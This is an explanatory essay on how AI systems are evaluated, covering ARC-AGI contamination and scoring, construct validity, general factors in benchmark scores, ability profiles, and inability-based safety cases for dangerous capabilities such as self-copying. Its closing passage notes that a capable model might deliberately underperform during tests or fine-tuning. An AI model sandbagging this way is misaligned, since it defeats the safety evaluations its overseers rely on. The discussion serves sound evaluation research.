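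Once a model has trained on such a dense sample, the whole format is in effect one task, and each private puzzle is a new example of it. The testers' task-level split then works like an instance-level split.

The foundation believes this has happened to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Its main published evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The testers sent the grids as arrays of digits, with a prompt that mentioned neither ARC nor any colors. The model's reasoning still included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colors ARC's display uses for those digits.

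Nothing about the digit 3 suggests green, so this is good evidence that the model had trained on a fair amount of ARC material. The color scheme appears in public code and discussions, so this isn't evidence that any private task leaked. ARC Prize (2025) thinks the familiarity helped, but is unsure by how much and can't tell whether any company prepared its model for the test on purpose.

### Small systems that do nothing else

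Very small programs have also done well on these puzzles, which suggests that solving them doesn't require general competence. The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has 7 million parameters, while leading language models have many billions. It keeps a draft answer and a working memory. In each of up to 16 rounds, it updates the memory several times and then revises the draft.

Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a somewhat larger network designed around the two-dimensional layout of the grids. Training it from scratch and generating its answers took a little over four hours on one graphics chip. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a program that uses no neural network. It searches for the shortest set of instructions that reproduces the example pairs,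 and takes about 30 seconds of CPU time per task.

| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 (%) | ARC-AGI-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20 | 4 |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 45 | 8 |
| Cognizant's network | 75 million | 76 | 17 |
| AlexNot | none | – | 13 |

Most of these scores come from public tasks, so they may be somewhat inflated. All three networks did far worse on ARC-AGI-2, where the rules are more complicated.

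Unlike the other systems, CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, has no training data beyond the puzzle it is solving. It starts each puzzle from random weights, trains on it for about 20 minutes, and looks for a compact description of it. Its 20% score therefore can't come from practice on similar puzzles. But Liao and Gu knew the format and built knowledge of it into the network, such as the fact that swapping two colors throughout a puzzle doesn't change its logic. In Chollet's terms, the system was solving puzzles it had never seen, of a type its developers already knew.

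None of the three networks can read a sentence. If a language model scored 45% on ARC without any preparation for it, that would be some reason to expect the model to handle other unfamiliar puzzles. The same score from the Tiny Recursive Model is evidence of little beyond its ability to solve ARC puzzles.

### From 24% to 91% in a year

The first public ARC contest, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The winner solved about 20% of the private tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. A team from Nvidia called NVARC won the 2025 contest with 24% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, using a model with 4 billion parameters, many generated puzzles, and further training on the examples in each test puzzle.

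In December 2026, Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC Prize with a score of 91.25%. Four teams passed 85%, the threshold for a grand prize that nobody had won before, according to the winning team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). Chen's system used open-source AI and ran without internet access.

Luck can't explain a rise this large. With 120 private tasks, a margin of error that covers all 3,543 teams at once is ±22 points, which still puts the winner's true success rate at 69% or higher. The result is excellent evidence that the winning program can solve new puzzles in the ARC format. But entrants had known that format for years and could practice on unlimited generated puzzles, so it is much weaker evidence that the program can solve tasks in other formats.

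ARC Prize also ran a contest on the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3, with 4,923 teams. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won it with a score of 72.56% and came second on ARC-AGI-2. Chen came second on the games, 1.40 points behind Tufa Labs and 11.86 points ahead of the third team. The same two teams therefore took the top two places in both contests, so something evidently carried over from still puzzles to games. We can't tell from the scores alone whether it was a general method in their programs or the teams' own know-how.

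### Making the private tasks different on purpose

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is the foundation's response to lookalike training. It consists of small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no instructions and isn't told what counts as winning. The first level of each game is easy and shows how the game works. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

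The new benchmark has 25 public games, 55 semi-private games and 55 fully private ones, whereas in ARC-AGI-2 public tasks outnumbered private tasks by about ten to one. The public games serve only to demonstrate the format. The private games are harder and mostly use different mechanics, so a developer who generates a million variations on the public games will cover few of the ideas in the private ones.

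On ARC-AGI-1, a large gap between a system's public and private scores was a sign that it might have overfitted. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 are harder than the public ones, so every system should score lower on them, and the size of the gap is no longer much evidence of overfitting.

The designers also wanted the games to differ from one another, and they used program length to check. Take the programs that solve game A and game B separately, and compare their combined length with that of a single program that solves both. If the single program is at least 50% shorter, the games are probably too similar:

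$$L(A \text{ and } B) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\big(L(A) + L(B)\big).$$

This is a sensible idea, but the threshold is lenient. Suppose each game needs a 200-line program and the two programs share 150 lines. A joint program needs 250 lines, which is 37.5% shorter than the 400 lines needed separately, so the games count as distinct even though three quarters of each solution is the same. If one game needs 100 lines and the other 300, they count as distinct even if the longer program contains all of the shorter one. The rule therefore catches only near-duplicates, and the designers have to judge other overlaps themselves.

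To make sure that the games were fair, the foundation paid members of the public to try them at a test center in San Francisco. In total, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. Ten people tried each game, and it could go into the test only if at least two of them finished every level on their first encounter with it. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means this, and not that a typical person can solve them all. A game that only one person in five could finish would still pass this check about 62% of the time. (Many of the games were easier than that, with six or more people finishing them.)

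The score compares the number of actions a system takes on a level, $a$, with a human baseline, $h$, the count of a fairly good player among those who completed the level. The system gets

$$\min\!\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

for each level it completes, and later levels count more. Squaring the ratio punishes trial and error severely. A system that finishes all the levels of a game with twice as many actions as the baseline scores only 25%, the same as one that needs four times as many actions would score without the square. So a score of 25% doesn't mean that the system solved a quarter of the games.

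### Preparing for one game or for the whole genre

The foundation wants to keep two kinds of preparation out of its official scores. *Task-specific overfitting* is preparation for the particular games in the test. To show how easy this is with public games, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on all of them by replaying human moves. *Domain-specific overfitting* is preparation for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, for example by training on generated lookalikes or by writing strategy advice into the harness.

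Keeping games private prevents the first kind but not the second. For its official leaderboard, the foundation therefore gives every model the same short prompt, telling it little more than that it is playing a game and should win, and provides no tools or strategy. This rules out custom harnesses but not lookalike training, because that happens inside the company before the model reaches the tester.

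Anyone may use the public games for research, but they are now too easy for that as well. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol on them as a coding agent. It completed every level and, in one setup, used 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. Because the model came out after the games, Rodionov claims only that the public set is saturated.

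The foundation bases its case against custom harnesses on an experiment in which it hired researchers to build general harnesses using only three public games. It then tested these harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers hadn't had access to. One harness, from Duke University, lets the model write Python code to search its record of past moves and screens. On a variant of a game called TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, BP35, the model scored 0% with and without the harness.

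The example doesn't quite support the foundation's conclusion that a harness's performance on games its designers have seen fails to carry over to unseen games. TR87 is not one of the three games the researchers built their harnesses for, so the 97.1% seems to be a case of successful transfer, at least if the variant wasn't close to a game they knew. The two results do show that transfer was very uneven. With this harness, the model went from failing to near-perfect play on one new game and gained nothing on another, so an average over a few games would be a poor forecast for the next one.

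It can also be hard to tell whether a harness contains preparation for the test or just makes a model more useful. Searching a record of past actions, for example, would help with many long tasks. A similar question came up when OpenAI reran GPT-5.6 Sol with settings that preserved its reasoning between moves, raising its score from 7.8% to 38.3%. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings if every customer can use them and the company didn't develop them for ARC-AGI-3. The rule seems reasonable, though outsiders can check whether customers have access to a setting much more easily than why the company developed it.

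### Isn't practice how people learn?

It seems unfair to hold prior experience against a model if we accept it in people. Medical students work through thousands of old exam questions, and nobody concludes that they know no medicine. The people who tried the ARC-AGI-3 games hadn't seen these particular games, but many had presumably played others, and all had spent years moving real objects around.

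Psychologists who study animals have long faced the same problem. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019), which adapts tests of animal intelligence for AI systems, points out that researchers interpret an animal's result in light of its evolutionary history, earlier training and familiarity with the equipment. They accept that every animal has a history, so they look for other ways it could have learned to pass the test, and they use batteries of different tests to see whether a success reflects the ability they were looking for.

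So the objection is right that practice isn't cheating. A company that needs a system to process invoices should train it on invoices. But practice can make a good score weaker evidence of ability on other tasks. A student who passes an exam after a few thousand practice questions has had to rely on understanding for much of it, because no student can work through every variation. A model can come much closer to doing so, and its score may then be weak evidence of understanding.

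Like AI systems, people reason much better about subjects they know. ARC Prize therefore overstates the difference when it goes further and argues that only AI reasoning depends on knowledge of the subject. In a well-known puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, people have to decide which cards to turn over to check a rule about letters and numbers, and most get it wrong. In 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox gave students a puzzle with the same logic about checking whether drinkers in a bar were old enough, and about three quarters got it right.

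A difference in the amount of practice is easier to defend. In the human tests of ARC-AGI-3, the median successful attempt took 8.1 minutes, including the time to work out what the game was about. A model that needs a million generated games first has learned much less efficiently, which makes it less intelligent by Chollet's definition. For a buyer who needs one fixed job done, efficiency may be irrelevant, since somebody else has already paid for the practice. Efficiency matters when a system is given a task that nobody foresaw, because nobody has generated a million examples of it.

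Experience can also hurt performance on unfamiliar tasks. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes the foundation's analysis of 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models repeatedly mistook unfamiliar games for Tetris, Frogger, Pong and other classics. GPT-5.5 took a game about combinations of keys for Breakout because the two looked loosely alike, and it wasted its moves on that theory. A person could make the same mistake but would probably drop the idea after seeing that the game didn't work like Breakout.

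Evaluators therefore need to measure whether practice has made a system better in general or only better at one format. The natural way is to test the system on a second set of tasks that requires similar abilities but that its developers had no reason to prepare for.

### Opus 5 on two sets of games

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, when the previous record was 7.8% and Anthropic's own Fable models were at around 20%. (By December 2026 the best official score was above 80%.) The foundation attributed the lead to better logical reasoning. But Opus 5 was developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so Anthropic could have prepared it for similar games. Anthropic hasn't explained the gain.

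Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private collection of interactive puzzle games, a statistical tie with Fable 5 and another model, Kimi K3. It improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In one game that used common puzzle mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in another, which combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on data from the same genre of game, but acknowledged that results on Witness can't show what Anthropic trained on.

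Greg Kamradt, one of the people behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that the puzzle with common mechanics may not test novelty and that one bad result could be an isolated lapse. Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, though it scored far lower overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had made broader gains on Witness, but much smaller ones.

Kamradt is right that two games prove very little. The overall scores are more informative, but the two tests use different scales, which affects the size of a gain. Because ARC-AGI-3 squares its efficiency ratio, a system that halves its number of actions on every level it completes can quadruple its score. The rise from 7.8% to 30.2% is nearly a factor of four. Opus 5 also solved five games that no model had solved before, so better efficiency doesn't explain the whole gain, but the scoring formula may explain part of the contrast between the two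 tests.

The comparison with Fable 5 is harder to dismiss, because a change of scale can stretch or shrink the difference between two models but shouldn't make it disappear. Opus 5 was well ahead of Fable 5 on the test whose format was public and level with it on the private one. Most likely, Opus 5 had become better at interactive puzzles generally and had also had more practice with something like ARC-AGI-3. To estimate the two effects separately, a tester could train both models on the same large set of similar games and then compare them, as Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt did with exam questions. Only Anthropic could run that experiment, because nobody else has the weights.

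## Does success on held-out tasks show general competence?

Even if a system does well on forty unseen tasks without special practice for them, its score covers only those forty tasks. To conclude that the system is generally competent, a tester needs a reason to think that a system that can do these tasks can also do others. A driving examiner has such a reason when they watch a learner for half an hour in one town and then pass them for every road in the country. Long experience has shown that people who can merge, park and judge distances in one town can do so in others. Without that experience, the test would show only that the learner can drive in that town.

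Researchers have tried three ways to justify treating success on held-out tasks as evidence of an AI system's general competence. Some look for evidence that scores on different tasks rise and fall together, which would let a few scores predict the rest. Others work out which abilities each task requires and how much of each ability a system has. A third group drops the idea of a hidden ability, defines generality as broad and even performance, and measures that directly.

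### Does a test measure what its name suggests?

*Construct validity* is the extent to which a test score supports the claim people make with it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, a mathematics contest that bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model could solve every problem and still make mistakes with larger numbers, so the score would be weaker evidence of mathematical ability than the test's name suggests.

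Most benchmarks come with little evidence that success on them shows general competence. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced tests for language models. About 78% of the articles defined what the test was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the test measured what it was meant to. In 12.3%, all the questions came from whatever was readily available, and in another 27.0%, some did. Just 17.1% drew any questions at random from a defined range.

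Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, make a more basic objection to tests of general ability. They argue that no benchmark can cover all of "language understanding" or "visual understanding", because any dataset is finite and built for a particular purpose. They compare such benchmarks to a museum in a 1974 Sesame Street book. Grover visits the museum, which claims to contain everything in the whole wide world, and finds a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. Their main cases are ImageNet, whose creator described it as an attempt to map the entire world of objects, and GLUE, a collection of language tasks that its makers presented as a test of general-purpose understanding.

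A test can be useful without covering everything, as driving tests are, so limited coverage can't be the whole problem. The more damaging criticism is about how the tasks were chosen. We would expect a benchmark for a general ability to use tasks picked systematically or from some theory of that ability. Raji and colleagues instead found collections of whatever tasks the makers had to hand. Success on an arbitrary collection gives no particular reason to expect success elsewhere.

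Comparing how tests rank models is one way to check whether the tests measure what they are meant to. Two tests of reasoning should rank models more similarly than a test of reasoning and a test of knowledge do. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the 48 that gave usable rankings. Rankings from reasoning tests agreed with those from knowledge tests about as well as they agreed with one another.

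They found the same thing in the answers to individual questions. They hid a fifth of the answers to a pair of benchmarks and predicted them using either a single ability score per model or a separate score for each benchmark. They measured accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Separate scores improved accuracy by 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks and by 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, so the two kinds of test were no easier to tell apart than two tests of reasoning. The method can find a difference where there is one, since separate scores improved accuracy by 0.062 when tests of refusing harmful requests were paired with tests of wrongly refusing harmless ones.

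The way a benchmark is scored also affects the rankings. In a regression on all pairs of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, sharing a format (such as multiple choice, or free answers graded by another model) predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a subject did. A tester who writes forty multiple-choice held-out tasks on forty subjects may therefore be partly measuring skill at multiple choice. The tester can fix this by varying the format, which is much easier than inventing a new kind of task.

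Sometimes a test doesn't measure what it is supposed to measure. In one question from BBQ, a widely reported test of social bias, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, but it may also just be bad at reasoning. BBQ's accuracy scores correlate more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other tests of bias.

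### One factor behind many scores

If tests of knowledge and reasoning rank models in much the same order, perhaps they all measure one general ability. Psychologists have argued about this idea since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on the others. They call the pattern a *positive manifold*, and they summarize it with *factor analysis*, a method that looks for a few hidden quantities that would reproduce the observed correlations. With a single factor, the model is

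$$x_{ij} = \lambda_j g_i + e_{ij}.$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the score of system $i$ on task $j$, scaled so that each task's scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The system's level on the general factor is $g_i$, also scaled to a variance of 1, and the *loading* $\lambda_j$ measures how strongly the task depends on that factor. The term $e_{ij}$ is the rest of the score, which is specific to the task. If these task-specific terms are uncorrelated with $g$ and with one another, the correlation between tasks $j$ and $k$ is $\lambda_j\lambda_k$, and the factor accounts for a share $\lambda_j^2$ of the variance on task $j$. The analyst estimates the loadings from the table of correlations. When the loadings are high, a few tasks are enough to estimate a system's $g_i$, which then predicts how the system will compare with others on the remaining tasks.

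In people, the leading factor typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance, and in language models it accounts for more. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75% of the variance. Every loading was above 0.76, so the factor accounted for at least 58% of the variance on each benchmark. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found 90% with 19 models and five benchmarks, and cites a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac that found 66% with 591 models and 12 benchmarks.

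Based on these numbers, a model that beats its rivals on a few held-out tasks will probably beat them on most other benchmark tasks. This result is useful, and much of what people believe about "better" models depends on it, but it shows less about general competence than it seems to.

A general factor can appear where no general ability exists. Suppose that systems have thousands of small, independent skills, and each task draws on a random half of them. Any two tasks then share a quarter of all the skills, which is half of what each one uses, and their scores correlate at 0.5. An analyst would find a strong general factor, but only because the tasks overlap in the skills they use. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this kind of argument against Spearman in 1916. Performance on a new task that used few of the shared skills would be hard to predict.

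The correlations may also reflect how models differ in size and age. Children with bigger feet know more words because both increase with age, but shoe size is little help in estimating a child's vocabulary once the child's age is known. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in language model scores is largely a stand-in for the number of parameters. Kearns built a statistical model in which size affects a set of abilities, and those abilities produce the scores, with some measurement error. The dominant factor disappeared, and the estimated abilities predicted scores on subtasks left out of the fit better than an approach that extracted factors directly. If Kearns is right, a good score on a few unseen tasks is evidence that a language model is large, and large models do better at most things. The score would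 be much less useful for choosing between two language models of the same size.

Krakauer raises a similar concern about time, since models went from being bad at everything to being good at everything. Within shorter periods, the leading factor explained 92% of the variance on four benchmarks up to March 2024, 80% over the next six months, and 64% after models specialized for reasoning arrived. The last figure is not evidence that models have become more or less general, because it comes from only four models. With four models and four tests, even unrelated scores would usually give a leading factor that explains over half of the variance.

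Some evidence suggests that the correlations weaken outside the usual benchmarks. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, compared models' scores on the ARC puzzles with their ratings on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. Models that did better on the puzzles did not reliably get higher ratings.

Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, asks whether systems that are better at some tasks must also be better at others, or whether this just happens to be true of the systems that exist. It can't be necessary, because if ten programs each did a different one of ten tasks perfectly and failed the other nine, the correlation between any two tasks would be −0.11 and there would be no general factor. People could build such a collection from existing programs, such as chess engines that play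 only chess and small networks that pass ARC tests but can't read a sentence. Analysts find a strong general factor because they include only language models, whose developers train them on much the same text, borrow one another's methods and aim for the same well-known tests.

The correlation might still become more or less dependable as systems improve. Spearman found that test scores correlated at 0.78 in a group of low-ability people but only 0.47 in a group of normal ability, which suggests that general ability matters less among more able people. Hernández-Orallo looked for the same effect among programs from the 2015 video game competition and among very simple computer-generated agents, but found neither that effect nor a clear one in the opposite direction.

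If a new system was built in much the same way as the systems in the analysis, the general factor makes its scores on a few unseen tasks a fair guide to how it will rank on others. The forecast may fail badly if someone has tuned the system specially for those tasks, because it then no longer resembles the systems that produced the correlations. This is probably the best reason for holding tasks out when arguing from a general factor.

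Even then, the forecast is only about how systems rank against each other. Factor analysis uses differences between systems, so a task that every system fails or every system passes adds nothing to it. A model could rank first on every benchmark and still be unable to do a particular task, if the other models can't do it either.

### Matching abilities to demands

To tell whether a system can do a new task, a tester needs information about the task as well as the system. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) describe both on the same scales in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They wrote 18 rubrics for what a question demands, including logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, and modeling other people's minds. Each runs from 0 for no demand to 5 or more, with sample questions at every level. For example, a classic psychological test question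 is where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away. This question might rate level 4 for modeling minds and level 0 for reasoning about quantities.

GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with those of a panel of five people. The researchers then ran 15 models on the questions and estimated each model's ability on each scale. For a given scale, they used only questions on which no other demand was higher, so that a failure was more likely to be due to the demand in question. They fitted a curve of roughly this form:

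$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{k(d-a)}}.$$

Here $d$ is the level of demand, $k$ sets how steeply success falls as demand rises, and $a$ is the model's ability, the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and averaged 62% on the questions used to estimate it. If a tester added hundreds of copies of the hardest questions, the average would fall below 40%, but the ability would stay at 4.3. Ability therefore depends less than the average score on the mix of questions in the test.

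One can predict how a model will do on a new question by comparing the model's ability profile with the question's demand profile, scale by scale. Zhou and colleagues give a simplified example with four scales. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 will probably fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because it falls two levels short on the second scale. Comparing totals would wrongly predict success, since the abilities add up to 9 and the demands to only 5.

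For each model, they trained a small statistical program to make the actual predictions from the 18 demands and a rating of how easily someone could guess the answer. They compared this program with one that used a numerical summary of the words in each question, and with a language model trained on the full text. The table gives each method's chance of assigning a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. A coin flip scores 0.5, and so does a forecast that uses only the model's average accuracy, because it gives every question the same probability.

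| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Language model trained on the text | Summary of the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Whole benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks, the demand ratings were no better than the trained language model at telling likely successes from likely failures. But the ratings' probabilities were more accurate, off by about 1 percentage point on average compared with 4, and they needed only four seconds of training on a laptop processor for each model, compared with 300 hours on a graphics chip. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the ratings were also better at telling successes from failures, while the summary of the words did no better than chance. This is fairly good evidence that the scales measure something that carries over between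 tasks. An average score on held-out tasks doesn't show which new questions a system will get right.

Still, 0.75 means the method puts one pair in four in the wrong order. The accuracy also fell most for the models people would now most want to predict. It fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on unfamiliar benchmarks for GPT-4o, but from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1, the strongest model in the study. Zhou and colleagues put this down partly to a shortage of very hard questions. If a model succeeds at nearly everything in the collection, it fails too rarely to show where its limits are. The problem must be worse for the models of late 2026, and the scales will need more levels.

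The scales also have gaps. All the questions are text, few require much modeling of minds or spatial reasoning, and none involves working for hours toward a goal. If a new task requires something that no scale measures, such as keeping track of a long project, the method will treat that demand as zero and overestimate the chance of success. Results on unfamiliar benchmarks can't rule this out, because those benchmarks also consist of written questions.

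A tester who has a profile of a system's abilities can use held-out tasks for a stricter test. The tester rates the demands of each task, records which ones the system should pass, and only then runs the system. If the forecasts are right on tasks unlike those used to build the profile, there is good reason to trust them on the next task. This supports only the limited claim that the system can probably handle tasks whose demands are well below its abilities on the measured scales. The margin is necessary because a system with an ability of 4 fails half of the questions at level 4.

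### Broad and even performance

Dhar and colleagues think that the search for underlying abilities is a distraction. People want systems that work across many tasks, and testers can measure this without assuming that intelligence is responsible. They first define a model's generality as its expected performance over a distribution of tasks. They then explain that this definition is not enough, because two systems can have the same average even if one fails only trivial tasks and the other fails only the hardest.

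Burnell, Burden and colleagues, in *Not a Number*, found a case like this in the Animal-AI Olympics, a contest where programs look for food in a simulated arena. Two entrants, Sparklemotion and Juohmaru, succeeded about equally often. Juohmaru did well when the food was large and close and badly when it wasn't. Sparklemotion's failures had no such pattern, except that it did better with food on its left than on its right. Anyone who had to use one of them would probably prefer Juohmaru because its limits are known.

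Hernández-Orallo points out two problems with measuring evenness by how much a system's scores vary from task to task. First, a system that fails every task is perfectly even, so evenness is worth having only together with decent performance. Second, if each task is either passed or failed, the variance of a system's scores is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is its average score, so every system that passes 70% of the tasks has the same variance, whether or not its failures follow a pattern.

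It helps to order the tasks by difficulty. Let $\psi(h)$ be a system's success rate on tasks of difficulty $h$. A general system, in this sense, handles nearly everything up to some level and then fails, while a specialist fails some easy tasks and solves some hard ones. Dhar and colleagues, adapting an idea from a 2021 paper by Hernández-Orallo and others, define generality as $1/S$, where $S$ is the spread of a system's successes over the difficulty scale:

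$$S^2 = \int_0^\infty (h-\bar h)^2\,\psi(h)\,dh,$$

and $\bar h$ is the average difficulty of its successes. As written, this penalizes ability. A system that solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder gets a generality of 0.31, and one that solves everything up to difficulty 10 gets only 0.11, though both are perfectly even and the second can do everything the first can.

A better version measures how much the system's breaking point varies from one kind of task to another:

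$$S^2 = 2\int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh - \left(\int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh\right)^2.$$

Both of those systems have a spread of zero. A system that solves half of all tasks at every difficulty level up to 10 has the same total success as the system that solves everything up to 5. But its spread is 5, because it breaks down immediately on half the tasks and only at difficulty 10 on the rest.

All of this assumes that tasks have a single order of difficulty, which is doubtful for AI systems. The kinds of models that win programming contests and contribute to machine-checked proofs in research mathematics also miscount coffee mugs. If testers rank tasks by the effort they take humans, such a system looks very uneven. Testers could instead rank tasks by how often AI systems fail, but then counting mugs becomes a hard task, and part of the unevenness disappears by definition. Human difficulty is probably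 the better scale for deciding what to delegate, because people already use it to guess what will go wrong.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how evenly 18 models perform on tasks that are easy for people. The exam has 544 questions in families of four close variants. One question asks how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

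On a single try, the five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right. Given four tries, they could solve every family. But when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants, they averaged 85.8%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between what a model could do given several tries and what it did consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

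Some of this drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent mistakes, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. But the same arithmetic applies in use. Someone who gives a system a thousand invoices needs it to be right on all of them, and a system that keeps its 97% accuracy on unseen tasks would get about 30 wrong.

The mistakes were also concentrated in visual perception, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving models more time to reason helped much less there than on text. A single average score would hide this weakness almost completely, and held-out tasks written only in text would not reveal it.

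The 86% figure presumably understates how consistent these models are on easy tasks in general. The researchers started each family from a question that at least one of five earlier models had failed, and they preferred failures that people would find absurd. The exam is therefore good evidence that surprising gaps exist, but weaker evidence of how common they are.

### Two systems that both average 70%

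In a hypothetical example, a company tests two systems on 100 versions of each of ten held-out tasks. The table gives the percentage of versions each system gets right.

| Held-out task | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize a contract | 75 | 100 |
| Translate a letter | 70 | 100 |
| Check an invoice | 65 | 100 |
| Write a database query | 70 | 100 |
| Answer a complaint | 75 | 100 |
| Schedule a week of shifts | 65 | 100 |
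| Find the error in a proof | 70 | 100 |
| Count stock in a photograph | 70 | 0 |
| Read a wiring diagram | 75 | 0 |
| Follow a floor plan | 65 | 0 |
| **Average** | **70** | **70** |

The company needs the repeated versions to see any difference between A and B. If it had tried each task only once, B would have passed seven tasks and A about seven, and they might have seemed equally good.

An estimate of a general factor that weights every task equally would give A and B the same score. A forecast of 70% on the next task would be about right for A but wrong for B, which gets either everything or nothing on each task. A profile of abilities would predict B's results much better, since a single demand, reading images, explains all of its failures. The profile would do little to improve predictions for A unless the ratings also separated the versions of a task that A gets right from those it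 gets wrong. A is the more general system by any measure of evenness.

The scores support different claims:

| Claim | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| It averages about 70% on this mix of tasks | Yes | Yes |
| It will succeed at least half the time on another task of these kinds | Probably | Only if the task has no images |
| It can do a new text task with little checking | No | Probably |
| It is competent in general | It is broad but unreliable | No |

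B's average also depends much more than A's on the mix of tasks. If the test had nine text tasks and one image task, B would score 90% and look far better than A.

Most companies would get more use out of B. They could give it contracts and invoices but not floor plans. Someone would have to check everything A did, because it gets four text tasks in a row right only about a quarter of the time. So the more general system isn't always more useful, and a buyer with a fixed job has little reason to pay for generality. A buyer who can't predict the tasks needs B's reliability across A's whole range. To show that a system has this, a tester has to report its lowest scores and its consistency for each kind of task, along with the average.

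## Can failure on held-out tasks show that a dangerous capability is absent?

Before releasing a model, a developer may have to argue that it can't do something dangerous, such as break into a power company's network or keep copies of itself running on rented servers. Letting the model try would be unsafe, so testers give it harmless tasks that need the same abilities. If it fails them, they argue that it would also fail at the dangerous act. But a model that has the ability can still fail if the testers give it a poor prompt or the wrong tools.

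### The inability argument

Engineers in industries such as rail and nuclear power write *safety cases*, structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, work out how an AI developer could write one. The simplest kind they describe is the *inability argument*, which holds that the system couldn't cause a catastrophe even if someone published it with every safeguard removed. It has six premises:

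1. A red team (people whose job is to think like attackers) has identified ways in which the system or its users could cause the harm.
2. The red team has designed *proxy tasks*, safe tasks chosen so that a system that fails them can't carry out those plans.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after developers fine-tune it to do them.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out the ability to do the proxy tasks, if the system has it.
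5. The system will remain unable to do them for as long as it is in use, even if it learns or people modify it.
6. The red team is about as good at finding harmful plans as the system and its users are.

In one example, the feared outcome is an AI system that gathers power by itself by earning money and copying itself on the internet. The proxy task is to use a web browser to open an account on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid jobs. If a system can't do that even after training on human demonstrations of the task, it presumably can't run a business. A developer would need a much harder proxy task for the web agents of 2026.

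Proxy tasks are no longer held out once the system has trained on them, which is fine when the testers want the highest possible score. Clymer and colleagues prefer supervised fine-tuning, which trains the system to imitate people doing the task. With reinforcement learning, a system that never happens to succeed gets no reward to learn from, so its continued failure is weaker evidence that it lacks the capability.

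Supervised fine-tuning can also fail to reveal an ability. The system might be able to do the task by a different method than the one demonstrated, the training might go wrong for technical reasons, or the examples might be too few or too similar. A capable model might also hold back on purpose, during the test or the training, and its score would look the same as that of a less capable model doing its best.

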